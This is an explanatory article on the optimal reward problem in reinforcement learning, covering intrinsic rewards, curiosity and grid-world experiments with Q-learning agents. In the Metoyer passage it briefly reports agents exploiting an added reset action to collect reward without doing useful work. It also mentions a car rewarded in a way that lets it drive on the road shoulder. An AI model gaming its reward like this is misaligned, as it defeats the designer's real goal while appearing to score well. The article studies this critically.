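# The optimal reward problem and curiosity as an aid to limited agents

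## What is a reward, and why might an agent's reward differ from its designer's aim?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a program or a robot, can learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The agent's designer has to decide what earns the reward, and commonly rewards whatever they want done without treating this as a choice. It is often a poor choice, because an agent with little foresight, or little time to learn, may achieve more of what the designer wants if it pursues something else. The optimal reward problem is to find what the agent should pursue instead.

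Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed the problem in evolutionary terms, with natural selection as the designer. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral dissertation that Singh and Lewis supervised, recast it as a question for an engineer building a single artificial agent. "Designer" here means whoever or whatever sets the agent's reward. For convenience, this includes writing as if evolution makes choices, though it does not literally do so.

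### A small world with worms and fish

One of Sorg's test worlds is simple enough to illustrate the terms. It is a six-by-six grid with some walls. The top right corner has an endless supply of worms, and the bottom right corner has an endless supply of fish. The agent can move north, south, east or west, pick up a worm, or eat. It can eat a worm in the worm corner, or a fish in the fish corner if it has brought a worm as bait. It can carry only one worm at a time. A fish leaves the agent satiated and a worm leaves it merely hungry, in both cases for a single time step. The rest of the time it is famished.

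The *state* is whatever the agent needs to know about its present situation to predict what comes next. Here it consists of the agent's square, whether it holds a worm, and its level of hunger, so there are at most 36 × 2 × 3 = 216 states. In each state the agent picks one of six *actions*, and after each action it receives a *reward*, a number that is 1 if the agent is now satiated, 0.04 if it is hungry, and 0 if it is famished. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions in every state.

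A good policy earns a lot of reward over the long run. The usual way to add up that reward is *discounting*, in which a reward that arrives $k$ steps later counts only $\gamma^k$ times its size, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the walk between the two corners takes nine steps each way (an invented figure). With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stays in the worm corner and eats on every step collects a discounted total of 0.04/(1 − 0.99) = 4. An agent that goes fishing gets its first fish on the eleventh action and another every twenty steps, for a total of about 5, so fishing is better. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the worms come to 0.2 and the fish to about 0.11, so the agent should never leave the worm corner.

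The *value* of a state is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from that state on. Value and reward can differ a great deal. For example, picking up a worm earns no reward, but standing next to the fish with a worm in hand is one of the highest-value states.

The agent does not know any of this at the start. In *Q-learning*, the method that both Sorg and Singh and colleagues use in their grid worlds, it keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$: its current estimate of the discounted total if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

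$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has landed in, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Sorg's agent has $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and every entry in its table starts at zero. When it eats its first fish, the entry for eating in the fish corner rises from 0 to 0.1. The entry for the step that brought it there stays at zero until the next time it carries a worm in, and then rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. The fish's value spreads back towards the worms by roughly one square per trip. The agent takes a random action on a tenth of its steps so that it does not settle permanently on the first thing that worked. Q-learning reaches the best policy for its reward in the limit if it keeps trying every action in every state,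 but the agent's lifetime can end well before then.

An agent can also *plan*. It uses its experience to build a model, which estimates the state and reward that follow each action, and tries out sequences of actions on the model before it moves. Planning lets an agent get more out of a few experiences than pure trial and error does, but it takes computation, and errors in the model lead to bad plans. The depth of planning is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. In the worm corner, a planner with a depth of three expects three worms if it stays and nothing if it leaves, because the fish is eleven actions away. It therefore stays and eats worms, even if its model is perfect and its discount factor is 0.99.

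### Scoring and steering

As Sorg points out, the standard set-up uses one reward function for two purposes. The designer judges the agent by how much reward it collects, and the learning or planning algorithm uses the same reward directly to guide the agent's behaviour. The *objective reward* is the function that measures what the designer wants, while the *agent reward* is the one the agent tries to maximise. Most work in the field makes them the same function, but the Q-learning rule doesn't require this.

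The reward hypothesis, the field's best-known statement about goals, holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Sorg quotes it from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. People dispute it, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the implicit assumptions that the field ought to reconsider. If the hypothesis is true, the designer can write the goal down as a reward, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should get that reward or a different one.

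Sorg gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. The direct solution is to reward wins, punish losses and give nothing for the dozens of moves before the game ends. A planner needs a lot of computation to take such sparse feedback into account, and a learner has difficulty using it. It might help to also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen, even though capturing queens is not the designer's aim.

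Engineers are usually advised to do the opposite and reward only the win, because a program that earns points for captures may learn to hunt pieces and lose games. That danger is real, but how much it matters depends on the program. If a program could search every line of play to checkmate, a bonus for capturing queens could only lead it astray. A program that looks four moves ahead will almost never find a checkmate, but it will fairly often find a chance to win a queen. The bonus can help this program because players who are a queen up tend to win. The best steering reward therefore depends on the agent, even though the score stays the same.

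The designer can then consider stranger rewards. Sorg suggests rewarding an agent for learning, or punishing it for entering situations that it models badly, which Sorg compares to anxiety.

Even two rewards that express exactly the same goal can make an agent behave differently. If 0.1 is subtracted from every reward in the fishing world, all lifetimes of a given length lose the same amount, so the designer's ranking of them does not change. But the true values all drop by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while the agent's table still starts at zero. Almost every action the agent tries now turns out worse than the table's initial estimate, so its entry falls below zero. Untried actions stay at zero and look best, so the agent tries them and explores far more than it did with the original reward.

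An agent's reward can also differ from its designer's aim by mistake, which is the more familiar worry. Sorg gives the example of a designer who fails to put the aim into numbers: they reward a self-driving car for arriving and punish it for crashing, then find it driving on the shoulder of the road because the reward did not penalize this. Sorg leaves this difficulty to other research and assumes that the designer's objective reward is already right. In the optimal reward problem, the designer deliberately gives the agent a reward that differs from the objective reward.

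### Where the signal comes from

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show an agent and an environment, with a "critic" in the environment that produces the rewards. Singh and colleagues consider this seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals. When a rabbit eats grass, the reward comes from the rabbit's own brain, for instance from its dopamine system, rather than from the meadow.

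They therefore divide the environment in two. The external environment is the world outside the animal. The internal environment is the parts of the animal that surround the learning component, including the critic. The theory's "agent" is then only the learning component, and the agent and its internal environment together make up the organism. In this view, every reward signal arises inside the organism.

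*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) draws on neuroscience to distinguish rewards from reward signals. A reward, in ordinary and psychological usage, is an object or event, such as a piece of food. A reward *signal* is what the brain's reward system produces in response. The numbers in the fishing world are reward signals in this sense, and they depend on the agent's level of hunger, which is internal to the agent.

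The same applies to machines. Outside critics that send a robot the right signal at the right moment are rare, as Sorg notes, so the designer normally builds the critic along with the rest of the robot. This is why the designer can freely choose the agent reward.

If all reward signals are internal, being internal cannot distinguish curiosity rewards from food rewards. Barto, Singh and Lewis add in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that most reward signals combine internal and external information. The signal from food, for example, depends on how full the eater already is, and a curiosity signal may depend on an event in the world and on how well the organism could predict it.

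### Kinds of reward, and two kinds of curiosity

A *primary* reward is one that the organism has from the start, because evolution or a programmer put it there. A *secondary* reward is something the organism learns to treat as a reward because it regularly precedes a primary one. In the Q-learning table, for example, holding a worm near the fish corner never earns anything, but after enough fish the agent's estimate for that state is high, and reaching it strengthens the behaviour that led there. Secondary rewards suit the particular grid the agent lives in, whereas a primary reward has to work in every grid the agent might have landed in, since it was there before the agent had seen any of them.

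The terms *extrinsic* and *intrinsic* come from psychology. Extrinsic motivation is doing something for a separate outcome, such as a prize or a meal. Singh and colleagues adopt Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's definition of intrinsic motivation as "doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". Barto and colleagues count intrinsic rewards as primary. If they were secondary, children would explore because exploring had brought them food before, but babies explore too soon after birth to have learned this.

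Barto doubts that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, and proposes a continuum. Behaviour at one end, like eating, contributes to reproductive success quickly and directly, while behaviour at the other, like play, contributes through a long and uncertain chain of causes. That seems about right for animals. Where a designer has written down an objective reward, we can use a cruder definition, in which an intrinsic reward is an agent reward for an activity that does not itself earn objective reward. In the fishing world, a reward for eating fish is extrinsic, and a reward for entering a square that the agent has not visited lately would be intrinsic.

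Curiosity is *instrumental* when someone seeks information because they expect it to serve another goal, such as looking up the time of a train in order to catch it. It is *terminal* when they want to know for the sake of knowing, like someone who enjoys learning the timetables of railways they will never ride. An agent needs no special reward for instrumental curiosity. If it plans far enough ahead and keeps track of what it does not know, it will search the far end of the grid because there might be something better than worms there, and it will stop when the likely gain no longer justifies the walk. Terminal curiosity has to be part of the agent reward, and it leads the agent to go and look even when it foresees no gain.

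An investigation can be an end in itself for the person who carries it out and a means to something else for whoever arranged it. Barto compares intrinsic motivation with basic research, which the engineer Vannevar Bush described in a 1945 report to the president of the United States as work done without thought of practical ends. The scientist simply wants to know, but the government funds the research because it expects something in return. Bush argued that industry would eventually stagnate without it.

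A designer who rewards an agent for finding things out is in the government's position. The reward may not be justified, because an agent that wants only fish already has a reason to look for fish. When does a designer get more of what it wants by making the agent value finding things out for its own sake? And if evolution was this kind of designer, is that why people and animals are curious?

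## What exactly is the optimal reward problem?

The optimal reward problem is to find the best reward for an agent, given what the agent is like, what world it will live in and how its designer will score it. Nobody can work out the best reward without knowing all three.

### The definition

Sorg writes the problem as one equation:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{R_O}(h) \;\middle|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right]$$

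It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $M$ is the environment.
- $R$ is a candidate agent reward, and $G(R)$ is the agent $G$ with that reward built in.
- $h$ is a history, the full record of what the agent observed and did from its first step to its last.
- $h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle$ means that $h$ is one of the histories that can result when this agent acts in this environment. There are usually many, because chance plays a part in the world and in the agent's own random actions.
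- $R_O$ is the objective reward. $U_{R_O}(h)$, the objective return, is the designer's total for the whole history.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, which here means the average total over all the possible histories, weighted by how likely each one is.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the search set, the collection of rewards that the designer is prepared to consider.
- $\arg\max$ picks the member of that set with the highest average, and $R^*$ is the name for the winner.

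So $R^*$ is the reward function in the search set that leads this agent, in this environment, to the highest expected objective return.

Only the agent uses the candidate reward function $R$. It shapes the agent's behavior and therefore the history, which the designer scores using $R_O$ alone. An agent could collect a lot of reward under $R$ and still get the lowest score under $R_O$.

The history begins at the first step, so the score covers what the agent does both during and after learning. A reward that leads to a slightly worse final policy can still be optimal if the agent learns that policy much sooner.

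Sorg allows a reward to depend on the agent's whole history. In the original 2009 definition by Singh and colleagues, it depended on the agent's state, which for a simple agent is just its present situation. The wider definition matters for curiosity because whether the agent has tried something lately depends on its past, not its current location.

The agent and the designer can also add up rewards differently. In the fishing world, the agent discounts later rewards, but the designer counts a meal at the end of the agent's life as much as one at the start. Sorg notes that this mismatch is common. Engineers often use Q-learning with discounting, because in many environments it will not converge otherwise, and then judge the result by the undiscounted total reward. Even an agent that has its designer's reward function may therefore pursue a somewhat different goal.

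In principle, the search set could contain every function from histories to numbers. That is far too many to search, so in practice the designer picks a family of rewards with a few adjustable parameters, and $R^*$ is only the best reward in that family.

### One world or many

Evolution does not design a rabbit for one particular meadow. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, therefore average over a distribution of environments. In Sorg's letters, their version is:

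$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each environment, and the fitness function $F$ turns a whole lifetime into a single number. The objective reward is now the one that adds up to fitness over a lifetime. For example, if fitness is the number of children, the objective reward can be 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise.

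Singh and colleagues deliberately leave open how evolution carries out the search, and this equation includes no genes, mutations or populations. In their simulations, they try a large number of rewards and keep the best. Their argument only requires that some rewards do better than others, so they don't need a truly optimal one.

The two versions look different, but Sorg gives a short reason why they are equivalent: a distribution of environments is the same thing as a single environment that begins with a coin toss. Suppose that food lies in the north if the coin lands heads and in the south if it lands tails, and that a certain reward leads the agent to 30 meals in the northern world and 10 in the southern one. Its expected score is 20, whether we call this an average over two worlds or the expected result in one world with a random start. In general,

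$$\mathbb{E}[F(h)] = \sum_{M} P(M)\;\mathbb{E}[F(h) \mid M],$$

so every candidate gets the same score under both descriptions, and the same candidate wins. The designer has to choose the reward before the toss. The agent does not see how the coin lands, and can only find out which world it is in by living there.

### The optimal reward is never worse

The definition comes with one general guarantee. Write $V(R)$ for the expected objective return of the agent with reward $R$. If the objective reward is in the search set, then

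$$V(R^*) \ge V(R_O).$$

$R^*$ is by definition the member of the set with the highest $V$, and $R_O$ is also in the set, so $V(R_O)$ cannot be higher than $V(R^*)$. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) spell out in *Strong Mitigation* that this holds for every agent and every environment, and Sorg adds that it holds even when the agent and the designer add up rewards differently.

This guarantee is too general to show much. The same argument proves that the best learning rate is never worse than 0.1, provided that the designer considers 0.1. The guarantee doesn't show that $V(R^*)$ is ever higher than $V(R_O)$. The two are equal if the search set contains only $R_O$, or if the agent already behaves as well as possible with the objective reward.

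Giving the agent a separate reward makes the designer's job harder. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) acknowledge this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, and say that designers therefore need to know when the extra work is worthwhile. They expect less opportunity to benefit from a separate reward as the agent's limits disappear.

Bratman and colleagues call it "weak mitigation" when the gain is greater than zero. They call it weak because it only requires that a better reward exists, however much computation it takes to find. A designer with a fixed amount of computing power might do better by using it for deeper planning than by searching for that reward.

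The guarantee also applies only to the true optimum. In practice, a designer estimates $V(R)$ from a limited number of trial runs and picks the candidate with the highest estimate, which may be partly due to luck. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran a search of this kind for agents that dealt with keys, doors and boxes in small grid worlds. Each candidate combined the task reward with an extra reward that depended on four kinds of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. Metoyer scored candidates by their average success rate over the course of training. The top three from an evolutionary search algorithm scored 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68 on six training runs each, but 0.59, 0.60 and 0.50 on twenty fresh runs each. The top three from a random search, however, did slightly better on the fresh runs than they had before.

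The guarantee can also fail to carry over when the world changes. Metoyer took the reward that the evolutionary algorithm had found and trained new agents with it in one of the same grid worlds, but added an action that reset the agent's internal "needs" to zero. Agents could use this action to earn the extra reward without doing anything useful. Average success fell from 0.83 to 0.14, lower than with the task reward alone. The task reward was in the search set, as the candidate that gives all four kinds of event a weight of zero, so the condition for the guarantee held. But the guarantee applied only to the world without the reset action. If Metoyer had searched with that action available, the true optimum could not have done worse than the task reward.

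### Two searches, one inside the other

Solving the optimal reward problem takes two searches. The designer searches for a good reward, and for each candidate reward the agent searches for a good policy. Bratman and colleagues explain that the agent's search has to run inside the designer's because a policy is only good or bad relative to some reward.

The simplest procedure tests candidate rewards one at a time, each in many randomly drawn environments. The candidate's score is the average objective return over these trials. In each trial, the agent lives a whole lifetime with the candidate reward. It starts every lifetime with an empty memory, so only the reward can carry knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

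Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the designer's search captures what is constant across environments, while the agent's learning captures what is particular to the one it lives in. Suppose the worm corner and the fish corner of the fishing world swap places at random between lifetimes. A reward for standing in the bottom right corner would then be useless, because half the time that corner would have only worms. A reward for eating fish would work in every lifetime, but the agent would have to learn the way to the fish afresh each time and store that knowledge in its Q-learning table.

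The agent also stays the same across environments, with the same short planning depth, poor eyesight or brief life in each. Singh and colleagues therefore expect the best reward to reflect the agent's structure as well as the environments. A reward could make up for an agent's weakness because the weakness, like the food value of fish, is the same in every lifetime.

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, distinguish a reward, which captures "what" the agent should strive for, from a policy, which captures "how" it should behave. Passing on a policy has an immediate effect, whereas a reward works more slowly because the agent still has to learn from it. But in their experiments, rewards remained useful when the researchers changed how the environment responded to actions or used a different kind of learning agent, while policies did not transfer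 well. They don't conclude that rewards are generally a better place to store knowledge, since that depends on what knowledge the task calls for.

The division of labour breaks down if there is only one environment and the designer knows it thoroughly. The designer could then reward the agent for each correct step along the best route, leaving it almost nothing to work out. Restricting the set of candidate rewards can prevent this. Sorg's fishing-world experiment had just one environment, but none of the candidate rewards could depend on the agent's location.

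### Worms, fish and the length of a life

Sorg used the fishing world, which the dissertation calls Fish-or-Bait, to find out how the best reward changes with the time available. The designer scores meals as before (0.04 for a worm, 1 for a fish), but stops counting after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Sorg tried horizons from 1,000 to 50,000 steps in increments of 1,000. The agent is the Q-learner from the earlier example, and it isn't given the horizon.

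A candidate reward consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, one each for being satiated (after eating a fish), hungry (after eating a worm) and famished. Sorg considered 39 values for each number, giving 39³ = 59,319 candidates, and estimated how well each did by running the agent repeatedly.

To make the comparison fair, Sorg also tuned the objective reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes how much a Q-learner explores but not the goal, so Sorg tried rewards of $1 + c$ for a fish, $0.04 + c$ for a worm and $c$ otherwise, and picked the best $c$ for each horizon. Without this step, a win for the optimal reward might only have shown that the agent needed to explore more.

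The optimal reward did best at every horizon. Its lead was small up to 25,000 steps, rose sharply from 26,000, and levelled off at about 450 points, the equivalent of 450 fish, from 40,000 onwards.

The lead depends on what the agent has time to learn. Living on worms is easy, since the agent only has to find the worm corner and stay there, whereas fishing takes a long sequence of correct actions. Sorg compared an agent that had the best reward for 25,000 steps with one that had the best reward for 26,000. The first agent soon settled in the worm corner. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, but then scored faster and had overtaken the first by step 26,000. By that time the worm-eater can have at most 0.04 × 26,000 = 1,040 points, so the other agent must have caught roughly a thousand fish in 14,000 steps, or one every fourteen steps. (The walk in Sorg's grid is evidently shorter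 than the nine steps assumed in the earlier example.)

The best rewards that Sorg found fall into three ranges:

| Horizon (steps) | Agent reward for a worm | Agent reward for a fish | What the agent lives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

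In the shortest lives the agent can't learn to fish in time, so there is no point in rewarding it for fish. In the middle range, the designer does best with an agent that avoids fish, even though a fish is worth 25 worms to the designer. The agent has enough time to learn to fish, but not enough to benefit from it afterwards. If it were rewarded with the designer's own scores, one lucky fish could raise the values in its table along the path to the fish corner, and it might then spend thousands of steps learning to fish. The negative reward for fish keeps it in the worm corner.

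At 26,000 steps the signs flip. The agent now passes through the worm corner on every trip and carries food all the way to the fish. The strongly negative reward for worms stops it from eating its bait.

With the best version of the objective reward, the switch to fishing comes only at a horizon of 40,000 steps. Below that horizon, the best $c$ makes the reward for a worm slightly positive. Above it, the best $c$ makes that reward slightly negative, so the agent is less inclined to try worms early on. Sorg attributes the delay to the agent taking much longer to become a competent fisher with the objective reward, which makes fishing worthwhile only over a longer horizon. The agent probably learns more slowly because no choice of $c$ can change the gap between the rewards for a worm and for nothing. If $c$ is −0.05, a worm earns −0.01 and an ordinary step earns −0.05, so worms are still the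 best option the agent knows until it discovers fish. A designer who can set the three rewards separately can make eating a worm worse than eating nothing.

The switch also depends on how often the agent acts at random. Sorg repeated the search with different rates of random action and found that the more random the agent was, the longer the horizon had to be before the optimal reward favoured fish. An agent acting at random may eat its bait. Suppose that it carries a worm for ten steps and that a random action is equally likely to be any of the six. If a tenth of its actions are random, the worm survives the trip about 85% of the time. If half are random, the worm survives only about 42% of the time, and the agent also wanders off course more. So at some horizons, an agent that rarely acts at random should get a reward for fish and one that often does should get a reward for worms, even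 though the world and the designer's scores are the same for both.

Some of the 450-point lead may reflect poor settings elsewhere in the agent. Sorg kept the learning rate and the rate of random actions at 0.1 in the main comparison, and an engineer limited to the objective reward could tune both. Singh and colleagues guard against this in their grid-world experiments with Q-learning by judging each reward on its best result over a range of these settings. Better settings might shrink the lead in the fishing world, but they would not make it less odd that, for the middle range of horizons, the best of nearly 60,000 rewards ranked worms and fish in the opposite order from the designer.

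An optimal reward can therefore be close to the opposite of what the designer wants, rather than a clearer or more encouraging statement of it. It can also fail badly outside the conditions it was chosen for. For example, the agent with the best reward for 25,000 steps was still eating worms at step 50,000, long after an agent that fished had overtaken it.

All 59,319 candidate rewards depend only on how hungry the agent is, so none of them involves curiosity. The definition doesn't favour curiosity either. A reward for playing with objects or trying new things can be optimal only if the designer includes it in the search set and it leads to more food than every reward given only for eating.

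## Do rewards for play and exploration appear when only food counts?

In 2009, Singh and colleagues ran two simulations in which the designer counted only meals, and searched for the best agent reward in each. Both of the best rewards depended on something besides eating. In one simulation, the best reward penalized thirst, although drinking did not count toward the designer's score. In the other, it rewarded opening boxes, even empty ones. But the experimenters chose in advance what a reward could depend on, and some of the benefit came from a quirk of Q-learning that makes an agent explore without being rewarded for it.

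Both simulations use a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four rooms. The agent is a Q-learner that starts without knowing the layout or the rules. Its moves sometimes fail and leave it where it was.

### Water that never scores

In the first world, Hungry-Thirsty, one corner has an endless supply of food and another has an endless supply of water. The two corners are chosen at random for each lifetime. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating ends its hunger for one time step and scores one point. Drinking scores nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again on every step. An agent that sets off for the food after a drink has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving still able to eat if the corners are five steps apart, and about 21% if they are fifteen steps apart.

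An agent reward in this world consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This one led to the most meals:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry on most steps, so the top row matters most, and it makes thirst cost 0.04 per step. (The bottom row seems to favour thirst, but Singh and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because the agent is so rarely not hungry.)

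The thirst penalty probably helps because it gives the agent feedback sooner. If reward depends only on food, drinking doesn't change the reward. The agent's estimate for drinking can rise only after it has found food and the value of a meal has spread back through the table from the food corner to the water corner. With the penalty, the reward improves as soon as the agent drinks, so it can learn the way to the water before it knows where the food is.

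Singh and colleagues compared the number of meals the agent ate under the best reward at each size of penalty. The number peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties led to more meals than the best reward that ignored thirst. Some of the other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but it then ate too rarely.

People who design rewards by hand overshoot in the same way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose a reward for a version of Hungry-Thirsty. One participant gave the agent 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0.5 or 1 for having eaten. The agent can then earn 0.5 per step by standing at the water and drinking. When the food is in the opposite corner, the agent would lose more reward by walking to it than it would gain by eating,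 so the best policy for this reward is to stay by the water and go hungry. Sixteen of the 30 participants chose rewards whose best policy was wrong when food and water were as far apart as possible.

### How a small penalty makes an agent explore

The most obvious agent reward for Hungry-Thirsty is a positive number for eating and zero for everything else. The best reward of this kind did very poorly. Singh and colleagues presumed that the reason was a lack of exploration, since this reward is never negative.

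The entries in the agent's table begin as random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001. Until the first meal every reward is zero, so each correction replaces one tiny number with another, and an action that led nowhere looks no worse than before. The agent can keep repeating the same few moves, and only its occasional random actions take it anywhere else.

Now suppose that every hungry step earns −0.05. As in the fishing world with 0.1 subtracted from every reward, an action looks worse than the untried ones once the agent has tried it, so the agent soon tries all six actions in a state. After that, an action's value depends on where it leads, because the correction includes the agent's best estimate for the next state. That estimate is well below zero in squares the agent has visited often and still close to zero in squares it has hardly visited, so actions that lead to familiar squares look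 worse. The agent therefore tends to head for the edge of the territory it knows until it finds food.

The effect is the same as starting with a table full of high estimates. Suppose the designer adds a constant $b$ to every reward. Write each entry in the new table as $Q + b/(1-\gamma)$. The target of the Q-learning correction is then

$$r + b + \gamma\Bigl(\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}\Bigr) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \frac{b}{1-\gamma},$$

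which is the ordinary target for the original reward plus the same constant. So $Q$ follows the ordinary rule throughout, and only its starting point differs: if the new table starts at zero, $Q$ starts at $-b/(1-\gamma)$. With $b = -0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is +5. If a meal is worth 1, the agent behaves as if it expected five meals' worth of reward from everything it has not tried.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, extended this result from tables to neural networks. In a maze with a single reward at the far corner, a Q-learner with a constant subtracted from its rewards learned faster than one with a bonus for rarely tried actions. They point out that a novelty bonus arrives only after the agent has tried a new action, whereas high initial estimates make the action attractive beforehand.

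Engineers deliberately adjust rewards or initial values to encourage exploration. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) recommends rescaling the rewards, then subtracting $1-\gamma$ from each, which is 0.01 when the discount factor is 0.99. Koenig and Simmons proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that penalizing every action, or changing the initial values, is enough to make exploration tractable for Q-learning.

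An agent can therefore explore thoroughly with a reward that does not depend on novelty. This makes the simplest food reward a misleading baseline, as the untuned objective reward would have been in Sorg's fishing world.

Singh and colleagues address this by including a fairer comparison, the best food-based reward. It has two free values, one for steps on which the agent has just eaten and one for all other steps. The second value can be negative, so this reward can also make the agent explore, but it can't distinguish a thirsty agent from one that has just drunk. In Hungry-Thirsty, every reward that beat it included a penalty for thirst. Optimism alone can't explain their advantage over the best food-based reward.

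### Boxes that are worth opening when they are empty

In the second world, two of the four corners have a box. The agent can open a closed box if it is standing there. The box is then half-open for one step and fully open after that. The food inside is prey that escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat it on the step right after opening the box. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing on each step, and it contains food again once it closes.

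Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 rewards under two conditions. The rewards could depend on the agent's hunger and on the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's location. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food for the first 10,000, so it cannot score any points in the first half of its life, whatever its reward.

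In their 2010 article, Singh and colleagues give the winning rewards in full:

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best food-based | Step: best | Step: best food-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
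| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, the best reward for a half-open box is still slightly negative. But a hungry agent gets −0.05 in every other situation, so opening a box is the best thing it can do while there is no food.

For the first 10,000 steps, the agent with the food-based reward gets −0.01 on every step whatever it does. The penalty makes it explore at first, but all its value estimates sink towards −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so opening a box never looks better than walking into a wall. When the food arrives, the agent still has to learn that boxes are worth opening, so its rate of eating climbs only gradually.

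The agent with the best reward gains 0.04 whenever it opens a box. Q-learning spreads that gain back along the route, so the agent learns where the boxes are, how to reach them and how to open them. When the food arrives, the agent is already opening boxes constantly and only has to add eating. It eats at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000.

The best reward for opening a box is larger in the constant condition, even though that condition has no practice period. This is probably because the agent must take two correct actions in a row to eat. An untrained agent that acts at random in front of a closed box has a one-in-six chance of opening it, but only a one-in-36 chance of opening it and then eating. With a reward for the half-open box, the agent can learn that the first action was right even if it gets the second one wrong.

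As with thirst, too much of this reward does harm. Some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents didn't stop to eat.

In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and compared the reward that Singh and colleagues had found with a simple handmade one based on food. The totals were 13,374 and 11,847, apparently summed over 30 lifetimes, which would mean about 446 meals per life instead of 395. This 13% gain gives some idea of how much the box reward adds, and it is much smaller than the comparison with an agent that barely explores would suggest.

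Dabney and Barto also disagree with Singh and colleagues about the best behavior in this world. The best reward makes the agent run back and forth between the boxes, while the food-based reward makes it wait at one box until that box closes. Singh and colleagues set the closing probability so that running would be better than waiting, since a box takes ten steps on average to close and the average walk is shorter. Dabney and Barto argue that waiting is optimal because the first box will probably close before the agent could reach the second. They put the probability of this at 0.684, although their formula and distances give about 0.57.

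Neither argument settles which policy is better, because the better policy is the one that takes fewer steps per meal. An agent that waits needs about twelve steps, two to open the box and eat and ten for the box to close. If moves never fail, an agent that runs needs about ten steps per meal when the boxes are five steps apart, but about thirteen when they are ten steps apart. The better policy therefore depends on where the boxes are, which the agent has to find out.

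### How much of this is emergent?

Singh and colleagues describe the rewards for water and for handling boxes as "emergent". The term is fair for the numerical values, because nobody specified in advance that water or boxes would help. The search could have given half-open boxes a zero or negative reward, and it could have left thirst out of the reward.

But the experimenters chose what the reward could depend on. In Hungry-Thirsty, the only options were hunger and thirst, so a reward that beat the food-based ones had to involve thirst, and in the Boxes world it had to involve the boxes. Singh and colleagues say they included the state of the boxes so that a reward could encourage playing with them, and picked the candidate values after trying various rewards in that world. So people came up with the idea of rewarding play, and the search then found that play was useful and how strongly to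 reward it.

Such short menus are practical because the number of candidate rewards grows exponentially with the number of features. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) used the same method with a somewhat longer menu and had to test 312,130 rewards in each of two environments. At 300 lifetimes per reward, that is about 94 million lifetimes per environment.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched a wider range of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty by evolving small computer programs that calculated the reward, rather than trying every combination of a few values. Programs that could use only hunger and thirst did better than the best reward found originally, because they weren't restricted to a coarse set of values. Programs that could also use the agent's position did slightly better still. Adding two or four irrelevant variables, which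 were random whole numbers from 0 to 4, slowed the search relatively little.

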